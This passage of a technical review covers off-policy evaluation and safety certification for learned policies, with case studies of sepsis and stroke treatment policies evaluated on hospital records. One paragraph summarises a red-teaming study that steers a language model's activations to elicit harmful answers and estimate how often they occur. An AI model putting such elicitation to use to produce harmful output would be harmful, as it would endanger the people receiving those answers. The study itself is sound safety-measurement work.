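Estimating survival and estimating failure give different failure rates in the earlier example, where the target policy takes an unlogged shortcut 10% of the time. As the log grows, the weighted estimate of one-step survival converges to 0.8505 and that of one-step failure to 0.0495. They add up to only 0.90 because the log has no data on the shortcut, which accounts for the other 0.10. Subtracting the survival estimate from 1 gives a failure rate of about 15%, which is correct if the shortcut always fails and too high otherwise. The direct estimate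 of about 5% is correct only if the shortcut never fails.

Capping leaves the same kind of gap even when coverage is complete. In the original example, capping the ten-step weights at 5 gives an average estimate of 0.34 for survival (true value 0.57) and 0.20 for failure (true value 0.43). An analyst who reported 0.20 would understate the probability of failure by more than half.

This conflicts with the earlier finding that counting failures often gives a more precise estimate than counting survivals. That advantage holds for a point estimate from a log with good coverage, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on failure, which capped data cannot supply. Without capping, the analyst would have to use the largest possible weight, which is 9,537 for ten steps in the example. With 1,000 runs, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound would then add about 82 to an estimated probability.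 It is better to compute a lower bound on survival and subtract it from 1.

The same precaution applies to cumulative cost. If no episode's cost can exceed $B$, the analyst can weight $B$ minus each episode's cost and compute a lower bound $L$ on the average of this difference. The expected cost is then at most $B - L$, and any episode missing from the log counts as if its cost were $B$.

A cost bound can also support a claim about survival, meaning that the policy stays inside a safe region throughout. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, cite such a result for a cost of 1 at every step outside the region. If the expected discounted cost over $T$ steps is at most $\gamma^T\delta$, the probability of survival is at least $1-\delta$. This holds because every step has a discount factor of at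 least $\gamma^T$, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that number. (Their printed formula adds $\gamma^T\delta$ to the cost, but the argument requires subtracting it.) The condition is strict, since guaranteeing 95% survival over 50 steps this way requires an expected discounted cost of at most 0.03 with a discount factor of 0.99, or 0.00026 with a factor of 0.9.

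Self-normalising removes the protection that survival estimates otherwise have. In the shortcut example the weights average 0.90, and dividing by that average raises the one-step survival estimate from 0.8505 to 0.945, as if the shortcut were as safe as the average logged action. Over ten steps the self-normalised estimate converges to 0.57, although the true survival probability is 0.20 if the shortcut always fails. Before self-normalising, an analyst should check the plain average of the weights, because a value well below 1 is a sign that part of the target policy's behaviour is missing from the logs.

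Self-normalised estimates also need their own confidence bounds because they are ratios, not simple averages. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound for single decisions from an Efron–Stein inequality, which uses how much an estimate changes when one data point is replaced. Such a bound accounts for noise in the weights, but it cannot reveal the risk of an action that is missing from the log.

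### When nothing has gone wrong

If a policy has completed 1,000 independent episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 0.3% for 1,000 episodes. The calculation applies to episodes of the policy under evaluation. For the slow and fast target policy, 1,000 logged ten-step runs have an effective sample size of about 12, and putting 12 into the formula gives an upper bound of about 22%.

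The 22% is a heuristic, not a confidence bound, because the 12 does not count independent runs of the target policy. The capped bound is proven, but even if every logged run had survived, it would typically show only that the ten-step failure probability is at most about 55%.

Ruling out a high failure rate takes far less data than measuring a low one. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of ordinary runs needed to estimate a failure probability $\mu$ with relative error $\epsilon$ as

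$$N > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\epsilon^2} .$$

Measuring a failure rate of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, provided none of them fails. For a rate of one in a billion, which Corso and colleagues mention as possible in safety-critical systems, measuring to the same precision would take about $10^{11}$ runs. These figures assume runs of the policy itself, and a log from a different policy usually has to be larger.

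### The whole distribution of outcomes

A bound on average cost gives little information about how bad the worst runs are. As a first step beyond the average, *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak et al., 2021) bounds the variance of the target policy's returns. This differs from the variance of the weighted returns, which also includes noise from the weights. For one-step survival in the slow and fast example, the target policy's outcomes have a variance of 0.052, while the weighted outcomes have a variance of 0.541.

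Estimating the complete distribution gives the variance and much else. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an importance-sampling estimator, introduced by Chandak and other colleagues in 2021, for the probability that a run's return $G$ is at most $t$:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega^i_{0:T-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le t\} .$$

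Replacing the return with a run's total violation gives an estimate of the probability that the total stays within any chosen limit. As with the survival estimate, an analyst can cap the plain estimate at 1 or self-normalise it.

Huang and colleagues note that the estimator's variance changes with $t$ and can be largest where $F$ is close to 1, so they also estimate $1 - F(t)$ directly. For violations, this is the probability that the total exceeds $t$. Estimating it directly may be less noisy, but missing coverage then makes severe runs look rarer than they are. Estimating $F(t)$, the probability of staying within the limit, and subtracting it from 1 errs on the cautious side.

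*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang et al., 2021) shows how one estimated distribution can support many claims at once. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution everywhere, then the estimate of any risk measure that satisfies a smoothness condition is within $L\varepsilon$ of its true value, where $L$ depends on the measure. Because all the measures are computed from the same estimated distribution, the guarantees hold simultaneously, however many measures the analyst reports.

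The error guarantee is looser for measures that focus on the tail. For outcomes between 0 and $D$, $L$ is $D$ for the mean and $D/\alpha$ for conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If outcomes lie between 0 and 100 and the estimated distribution is accurate to within 0.02, the guaranteed error is at most 2 for the mean but 40 for the average of the worst 5%.

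Value-at-risk, the cost that a run stays within with a chosen probability, has no such guarantee. If 95.1% of runs have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 100, the 95% value-at-risk is 0, but it jumps to 100 if the share of runs with zero cost falls to 94.9%.

The 2022 paper also proves a limit on what any estimator can achieve. Once the log is large enough, every estimator has some problem in the class studied for which its expected largest error is at least a constant times

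$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\omega_{0:T-1}^2\big]}{n}} .$$

The capped importance-sampling estimator matches this rate up to a constant. In the slow and fast example, with ten steps and 1,000 runs, the square root is 0.29. A better formula therefore cannot remove the difficulty in the worst case. Problems in which the same states recur can be much easier, which is why fitted Q evaluation did well in the one-state example. Huang and colleagues also develop a doubly robust estimator of the distribution, which has much lower variance when its model of the environment is good.

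### The best-looking policy

The discussion so far assumes that the policy was fixed before the evaluation. But developers often evaluate many policies on the same log and keep the one with the highest estimate, as researchers have done when using hospital records to compare treatment policies.

Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true survival probability of 0.90, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 20 estimates averages about 0.956. A 95% lower bound, set 1.645 standard deviations below the estimate, is valid for each policy alone. But for the policy with the highest estimate, the bound is above the true value in 64% of logs, because it is too high whenever any of the 20 bounds is.

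One correction is to divide the allowed error $\delta$ equally among the candidates. In the example, the bound must then be 2.81 standard deviations below the estimate. In the formula for capped returns, $\ln(2/\delta)$ rises from 3.7 to 6.7, a modest increase for 20 candidates. But a learning algorithm may search millions of policies without counting them, so the practical solution is to test its final choice on data it never used.

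Repeating the test increases the total probability of error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, present an algorithm that returns a policy below the user's performance floor with probability at most $\delta$, and then run it repeatedly to keep improving the policy. The paper originally bounded the total error probability over $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and ten rounds, the correction raises the bound from 10% to 50%.

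*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) collects new test episodes in every round and deploys a policy once the lower bound on its value exceeds the behaviour policy's value. The new episodes prevent the learner from fitting to the test data, but each round gives a bad policy another chance to pass. If ten successive policies were all just below the required level and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40% of the time.

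Their lower bounds come from bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the test episodes. They call these bounds approximate and use them because strictly guaranteed bounds need much more data. The approximation is dangerous when failures are rare. If no test episode failed, the self-normalised survival estimate is exactly 1 in every resample, so the bootstrap lower bound is also 1.

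### A test that can refuse

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made the safety test part of a general framework for designing learning algorithms, which they call Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines undesirable behaviour and chooses the error probability $\delta$. A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. It uses the other part only to compute a confidence bound on the undesirable behaviour. If the bound meets the user's limit, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

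The guarantee requires that the algorithm be able to refuse to return a policy. If it always had to return one, it would sometimes return an unsafe policy when there was too little data or when no policy could meet the requirement. A refusal does not show that the candidate is dangerous, since the log may be too small to show that it is safe.

The probability $\delta$ is also easy to mistake for a collision rate. If the limit is one collision per 100 runs and $\delta$ is 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that exceeds the limit. A policy that meets the limit may still collide in 1% of its runs.

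The framework covers more than sequential decisions. In a test its designers describe on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website, algorithms used data from 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance-exam scores. Three standard algorithms had average errors that differed between men and women by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women. The Seldonian versions had to keep the difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They succeeded and never returned "No Solution Found". This is encouraging, but the test was a one-step prediction problem with a large dataset and no shift between policies.

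The insulin example is closer to off-policy evaluation. A calculator decides how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to that person. A medical researcher labels past blood-sugar records that show dangerously low levels. The algorithm may then change the calculator only with high confidence that such episodes will not become more frequent. The researcher does not need to know which calculator settings would cause them. Because the requirement only compares the new calculator with the current one, a calculator that already causes many low-sugar episodes could pass without improving. According to Stanford News (2019), the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

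### Certifying the data instead of the policy

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) apply a test with a refusal option to an easier target. They certify that a training set contains few unsafe episodes, meaning episodes whose total cost exceeds a budget, and then train a policy to imitate that set. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down a cost for every step, but a person can still compare short clips and sometimes judge whether a whole episode went over budget.

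A model trained on the comparisons gives every episode a safety score. The method then draws 200 episodes at random from the log and obtains a safe-or-unsafe label for each. It first tests the 15% of the log with the highest scores, using an exact hypergeometric test, the counterpart of a binomial test for sampling without replacement. The selection passes if it has implausibly few unsafe labels for a selection in which more than a share $\alpha$ of episodes are unsafe. The method then tries larger selections until one fails. The probability of certifying a selection that exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$.

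The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes would fall in the first selection, which would pass if at most four of them were unsafe. Across 15 simulated tasks, the method certified a selection on four and none on the other 11. When it certifies none, it still trains a policy on a conservative selection and reports it as uncertified. Certified or not, the policies stayed within the cost budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the method certified no selections.

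Repeated random draws of the labels confirmed the guarantee, with a false-certification rate of at most 7.8%. On the Ant task, however, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how often a draw produces a wrong certificate but not the share of certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated certification rate with each certificate. The same caution applies to any test that can withhold a certificate, including a Seldonian one.

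Selecting safe episodes for training does not guarantee a safe policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. A baseline that imitated only episodes within budget also produced policies that exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. To make a claim about the deployed policies, Haroon and Fleming had to run them. Using a strict bound on expected cost, they could then certify ten of the 15 tasks on every training run. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments do not show how well human judgements would work.

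The certificate is available before any policy exists, and developers can reuse the selected data with other learning methods. Unlike an off-policy estimate, though, the certificate does not describe any particular policy.

### Choosing where to sample

An evaluator who can safely generate new data can get a much better estimate than one limited to the behaviour policy's choices in a fixed log. Corso and colleagues note that the ideal sampling distribution contains only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the target policy. Every sample then has the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so the estimate has no variance. Sampling from this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, but an algorithm can approximate the distribution.

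In the slow and fast example, an evaluator who can choose only the actions minimizes the variance of the one-step failure estimate by going fast about 76% of the time, compared with 20% in the log. This reduces the variance per run from 0.125 to 0.040. It also causes more failures, so this sampling policy should be run in a simulator.

Corso and colleagues learn such a sampling policy for simulated control systems. Early in training there may be no failures to learn from, so their method starts with a lower threshold for failure and raises it as the sampled runs get worse. The method can also vary the environment instead of the policy's actions, for instance by changing how a pedestrian moves in front of a self-driving car. They use several sampling policies at once because a single one may find only one kind of failure.

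Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same idea to estimate how often a language model answers a particular query harmfully. The model under test is the target, and the samples come from a version modified by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. A separate model judges each answer, and the importance weights correct for the steering. Mixing the original and steered models' word probabilities, or switching back to the original model partway through an answer, can keep the weights manageable.

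Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling. They report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

Testing each query once can miss this risk almost entirely. Llama-3.1-8B, one of five openly available models in the study, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once with its most probable words. When sampled randomly 10,000 times per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a query could also change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

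The method needs access to the model's weights, and the judge can make mistakes. The reference estimates used 10,000 ordinary samples per query, and the comparison left out queries for which none of those samples was harmful, so nobody has checked the method on the rarest harms. The method also estimates failure directly, so harmful answers it misses make the model look safer than it is. If the steered model seldom produces a kind of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

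## Evidence from patient records

Hospitals record treatments and deaths in detail, but they cannot test a new policy on patients just to measure its death rate. Researchers therefore use hospital records to study how off-policy estimators behave on real logs, with doctors' treatment decisions as the behaviour policy. Most studies give a positive reward at the end of the record if the patient survived and an equal negative one if the patient died. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no discounting, a policy's value is $2S-1$, where $S$ is the survival probability, so a value of 0.7 means 85% of patients survive.

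### The AI Clinician

The best-known case is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers scored treatments from −100 to +100 by survival at 90 days and solved the resulting decision process for the policy with the highest expected return.

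Grouping the patients differently produces a different policy, so the team built 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, which they estimated by self-normalised importance sampling. They reported that the chosen policy's value was on average reliably higher than that of the doctors' policy. In a second, larger set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched those the policy recommended.

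If all 500 candidates had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would have been about three standard errors too high on average.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the work in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The left column gives the criticisms as restated in the reply.

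| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| A policy of never giving either drug usually scores higher than the doctors, and the same flaw affects the AI policy's score. | The estimate for that policy uses only untreated patients, who are the healthiest. The AI policy gives more vasopressors than the doctors did, so the flaw does not carry over. |
| A new version of the system, built from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, recommended questionable doses for one patient. | This was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and one hand-picked case proves nothing. |
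| The reward ignores short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. | Trials have shown that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. |
| The system gives vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. | Doctors do not know the best time to start them. The system may have learned some wrong decisions, so it needs prospective testing. |
| The second database has an implausibly high rate of sepsis, 83.5%. | The rate is about 10.4% once patients with no sign of infection are counted. |

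The first row matters most for off-policy evaluation. The reply correctly explains the no-drug policy's score, but the same explanation applies to any policy that recommends a single treatment in each state. For such a policy, importance sampling relies on patients whose doctors followed the recommendations throughout, and long records seldom match completely. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, about one in 8,000 records with 13 decisions will match. The AI policy gives more vasopressors than the doctors did, but this does not show that the patients who matched it were typical.

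Komorowski and colleagues say they allowed only treatments that doctors had given fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the logged decisions matched the recommended treatment. The restriction rules out treatments that nobody had tried, but a treatment chosen 5% of the time still has an importance ratio of 20 at every step.

The researchers also tested their model of the patients by simulating 2.5 million records under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, very close to the actual 22.5%. However, this test covers only the doctors' policy, whose mortality can be calculated directly from the log. A model could match that figure and still be badly wrong about treatments the doctors rarely chose.

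Komorowski and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the system is far from ready to recommend doses to patients. This caveat limits their claims about the system but does not settle whether its estimated advantage over doctors was real.

### Four estimators and fifty splits

Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors also contributed to a more sceptical study of the same database, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The study used records of 19,275 sepsis patients, again with 750 states and a decision every four hours. The researchers split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% and evaluating it on the other 20%. They compared per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator (a learned value function corrected with reweighted data), and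 a self-normalised version of each.

Every policy's true value had to lie between −100 and +100, but the two estimators without self-normalisation gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. The self-normalised estimators gave believable values, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that the failure of the other two should reduce confidence in these as well. Self-normalising makes extreme estimates less likely, but it does not increase the number of patients an estimate is based on.

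A fitted model of the patients gave much steadier values, which were too good to be true. With a discount of 0.95, an average record of 13 decisions and a mortality of 21%, the doctors' value should be about

$$0.95^{13} \times (79 - 21) \approx 30 .$$

A value of 50 would already mean that nobody died, but the model's estimates for the learned policy reached 70. By the same formula, a value of 70 requires zero mortality and records about seven decisions long.

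The choice of estimator also changed which policy looked best. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors' under the self-normalised doubly robust estimator, but it showed no clear advantage under self-normalised importance sampling, which does not use the fitted model. With the latter estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. Gottesman and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fitted model, whose optimistic predictions carry over into the doubly robust estimate.

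Each test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero under the learned policy, and their records averaged 3.7 decisions, compared with 13 for the whole group. Under a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their records averaged six decisions. Even for the fixed policy closest to normal practice, the evaluation therefore used only 4% of the patients, and their stays were unusually short.

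The learned policies also varied with the random starting point used to group patients. In a separate test with 100 states, Gottesman and colleagues repeated the grouping from different starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. A search through hundreds of groupings therefore compares very different policies, and one of them could easily score well by chance.

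They also examined the other main evidence for the AI Clinician, that mortality is lowest when actual and recommended doses match. A plot of mortality against the difference between the two doses forms a U with its lowest point at zero. They obtained the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that gave none. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones given. The distance from the recommendation therefore mostly reflected how much drug the patient had received. The AI Clinician's version of the plot also averaged the differences over a patient's stay, so a litre of fluid more than recommended followed by a litre less counted as a perfect match. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their reply.

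### Why giving no treatment can score well

An invented example separates two causes of the no-treatment result. Of 1,000 patients, 600 have mild disease, and 95% survive with or without the drug. The other 400 have severe disease, and 65% survive with the drug and 30% without it. Doctors treat half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones. Overall survival is 83% under the doctors' treatment choices and would be 69% if nobody received the drug.

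Suppose first that the log records severity. The only untreated patients are 300 mild ones, each with an importance weight of 2. Self-normalised importance sampling averages their outcomes and estimates a 95% survival probability under the no-treatment policy. This estimate is unreliable because 40% of the patients in the log have no untreated counterpart. The missing coverage can be detected from the weights, which average 0.6 over the whole log instead of 1.

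If severity is missing from the log, doctors appear to leave 30% of all patients untreated, and each untreated patient has a ratio of 3.33. The estimate is again 95%, but the weights now average exactly 1 and the effective sample size (roughly the number of patients the estimate depends on) is an adequate 300. The error in this case comes from confounding, which does not show up in the weights.

Real records can have both problems at once. Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost none of these patients had gone untreated in the log, and those who were treated often died, so the algorithm favored the option with few recorded deaths.

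### A stroke registry of 129,000 patients

A much larger log does not necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studies drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a Korean registry of 129,033 admissions. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. Each record has only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six possible treatments. The reward depends mainly on disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee works for a medical-AI company.

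The effective sample size for the learned policy was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. About 1.7% of the patients died in hospital, so a group of 94 would include one or two deaths, which is far too few to estimate survival.

The learned policy's preference for anticoagulants alone, which Rhee gives as the reason for the extreme weights, cannot fully explain them. Doctors prescribed anticoagulants alone to only 2.5% of patients, but a treatment with that probability has a ratio of at most 40, so two such decisions give a weight of at most 1,600. A weight near $10^{15}$ requires the fitted model of the doctors to give the patient's actual treatments a joint probability of about one in $10^{15}$. That is roughly one in 30 million for each decision, which is too small a probability to estimate from a registry of this size.

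If the two figures describe the same weights, the average weight must be at least 200 billion, although correct importance weights average 1. (This follows from the formula for the effective sample size and is not in the paper.) Much of the difficulty in evaluating the policy therefore probably comes from errors in the estimated action probabilities, and the same policy might look easier to evaluate with a better model of the doctors' choices.

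Rhee relied instead on fitted Q evaluation, which estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the doctors', with a p-value of 0.048. Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration to the reward raised the difference to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the larger difference is 6% of a point.

A doubly robust estimate with the weights capped at 10 differed from the first of these results by 0.055, eight times the improvement. Rhee had set 0.02 as the largest acceptable difference. Even that limit is too loose, because two estimates of the policy's value could differ by 0.02 with one above the doctors' value and the other below it.

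Rhee then asked whether the improvement reflected the treatment or the patients' condition on arrival. A model predicted each patient's disability after three months from 743 characteristics other than treatment, and explained 70% of the variation. Rhee subtracted this prediction from the actual outcome, so that the reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected. Rhee then trained and evaluated a policy with the new reward.

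| Reward | Estimated improvement over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus its prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year minus its prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

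Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Sicker patients receive different treatment and have worse outcomes, and the estimator wrongly attributes part of the difference in outcomes to the treatment.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Subtracting a prediction $f(x_0)$, based only on the patient's condition on arrival, lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, because every policy starts with the same patients. Apart from discounting,

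$$\big(J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[f(x_0)]\big) - \big(J(\pi_b) - \mathbb{E}[f(x_0)]\big) = J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) .$$

It follows from the definitions that a correct evaluation of two fixed policies would give the same difference before and after the subtraction. The drop from 0.0101 to 0.0025 therefore means that either the regressions failed to separate prognosis from treatment or the comparison changed. The comparison did change in at least two ways, because the new reward produced a new policy and also dropped some extra terms for death and good recovery. The drop is strong evidence that the original result was fragile, but weaker evidence about how much of that result was due to confounding.

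The study also shows how a standard check can give false reassurance. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The improvement of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.4, which suggests a very robust result. Rhee argues that the check does not cover prognosis that is built into the reward. The method of converting the improvement to an E-value is also questionable, as Rhee partly concedes. It uses the improvement divided by its standard error, so a tiny effect measured precisely gets a large E-value. Treating all 15 cross-validation results as independent, instead of three, raises the E-value from 18 to 302 with no change in the effect.

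Rhee concludes that the data do not support a clinically meaningful improvement over the doctors. Rhee does not present the adjusted figures as causal effects of treatment or conclude that learned policies are useless for stroke care elsewhere. These hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The records were also a poor test of sequential decisions, since 98.3% of the recorded features hardly changed between the first decision and the second.

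### Language-model policies for sepsis

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, also used MIMIC-III, with a policy built on a language model. The model is trained to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. At each decision, the system samples eight proposals from the model and scores them with a separately learned value function, which gives two estimates for each proposal. The system discards proposals whose estimates disagree too much, unless that would leave none, and chooses the highest-scoring one that remains. Pei and colleagues derive the exact probability of each final choice, which is the numerator of the importance ratio. The denominator is the probability that doctors would make the same choice, and it still has to be estimated with a fitted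 model.

On 500 test patients, the self-normalised doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the doctors. The difference of 0.214 had a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q evaluation also gave a higher estimate for the new policy, 0.685 compared with 0.567 for the doctors.

The first comparison had an effective sample size of 1.9. The largest weight was 333 times the average, so one patient out of 500 accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues had also capped 47% of the individual ratios. The narrow interval is weak evidence that the comparison is reliable, because it comes from resampling the same 500 patients with the fitted models held fixed.

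Even a numerical model trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46. Pei and colleagues gave it the same design as the model that estimated the probabilities of the doctors' actions, but trained it separately and shifted its probabilities towards its most likely actions. The patients averaged nearly ten decisions each. If every decision contributed equally, a mean squared ratio of about 1.7 per decision would be enough to reduce the effective sample size from 500 patients to 2.5.

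| Policy under evaluation | Patients in the test | Patients who carry the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sepsis policy (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 25 with a weight above zero |
| Doctors' most common choice (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 167 with a weight above zero |
| Learned stroke policy (Rhee) | 44,894 | 93.6 effective |
| Numerical imitation of doctors (Pei and colleagues) | 500 | 2.46 effective |
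| Language model with value-based choice (Pei and colleagues) | 500 | 1.9 effective |

The first two rows give the number of patients with nonzero weight, so their effective sample sizes could be even smaller. Gottesman and colleagues had suggested evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability, because more patients then keep a nonzero weight. The imitation policy in the fourth row does this, and many more patients have nonzero weight, but two or three still dominate the estimate.

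Some estimates in this study fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The doubly robust estimate was −1.498 for a policy that chose at random and 1.136 for one that used the value function alone. Fitted Q evaluation gave +0.395 for the random policy, so the two methods' estimates had opposite signs.

Mortality among the test patients was 15.2%. If records stayed the same length, the main result, a gain of 0.214, would mean mortality fell by nearly 12 percentage points, to about 3.5%. Preventing three-quarters of sepsis deaths seems an implausibly large effect for a change in dosing.

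The log contains the results of the doctors' own policy, so fitted Q evaluation can be checked against them. Given the mortality and the average record length, the value of the doctors' policy should be roughly 0.64, which is close to the doubly robust estimate. Fitted Q evaluation gave 0.567, an error of about 0.07. That is more than half of the 0.118 advantage it estimated for the new policy. Similar errors for both policies might cancel, but there is no way to confirm this from the log.

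Pei and colleagues repeated the study with 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing. They mixed each policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour, which kept every importance ratio below 20 and the effective sample size reasonable. The new policy's advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, and the random policy scored the same as the doctors. The mixing may not be the only reason for these results, because the hospital, patients and set of actions were also different. A drawback of mixing is that the policy being evaluated is no longer the one a hospital would want to use.

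The paper claims a higher estimated value and a method for writing a language model's recommendations as explicit probabilities. It does not present the result as a treatment effect or a change in mortality, and it says that clinical use would require prospective evaluation. It also does not credit the language model with the gain, since the numerical imitation model did about as well once the value function selected among its proposals.

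### Asking doctors about treatments not given

When the log lacks examples of a treatment, an evaluator can ask specialists to estimate how logged patients would have fared with it. These counterfactual annotations add information from outside the log, and it is easy to calculate how much they reduce accuracy for a single decision.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 similar patients received a new treatment and 80% of them survived. From the log alone, the estimated survival rate under that treatment has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Specialists then estimate the chance that each of the other 950 would have survived under the treatment. If their judgements are right on average, averaging over all 1,000 patients makes the estimate much more precise. If the specialists overestimate survival by 10 points on average, the estimate is 89.5%, and asking them about more patients would not correct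 the error.

To test their accuracy, the specialists could judge the 50 treated patients without seeing the outcomes. But with so few patients, a 10-point bias would be less than two standard errors from zero. Subtracting the measured bias from all the annotations removes the bias on average but brings back most of the uncertainty that the annotations were supposed to remove. Annotations therefore help most when specialists understand the treatment well, for instance from using it on similar patients elsewhere. For a long stay, specialists would also have to predict how the patient's condition changes after each decision, which is much harder than judging a single choice.

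### Diagnostics for a hospital log

These studies support a set of inexpensive checks, all of which an evaluator can carry out before believing an estimated improvement.

| Check | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report the average weight, the largest weight and the effective sample size | Missing treatments, extreme weights, a poor model of the doctors | Unrecorded severity |
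| Describe the patients with the most weight | An estimate based on short stays or mild cases | Differences that the log does not record |
| Evaluate random treatment and no treatment | An estimator that rewards a policy for selecting healthy patients | Errors specific to the new policy |
| Estimate the doctors' own survival and compare it with the log | Errors in the value function or the patient model | Errors about treatments that doctors rarely chose |
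| Convert the estimated value into deaths | Impossible or implausible claims | Errors of a believable size |
| Compare estimators that use different information | Sensitivity to the weights or to the regression | Errors that the estimators share |
| Subtract predicted prognosis from the outcome and evaluate the same policy again | Regressions that confuse prognosis with treatment | Prognosis that depends on unrecorded facts |

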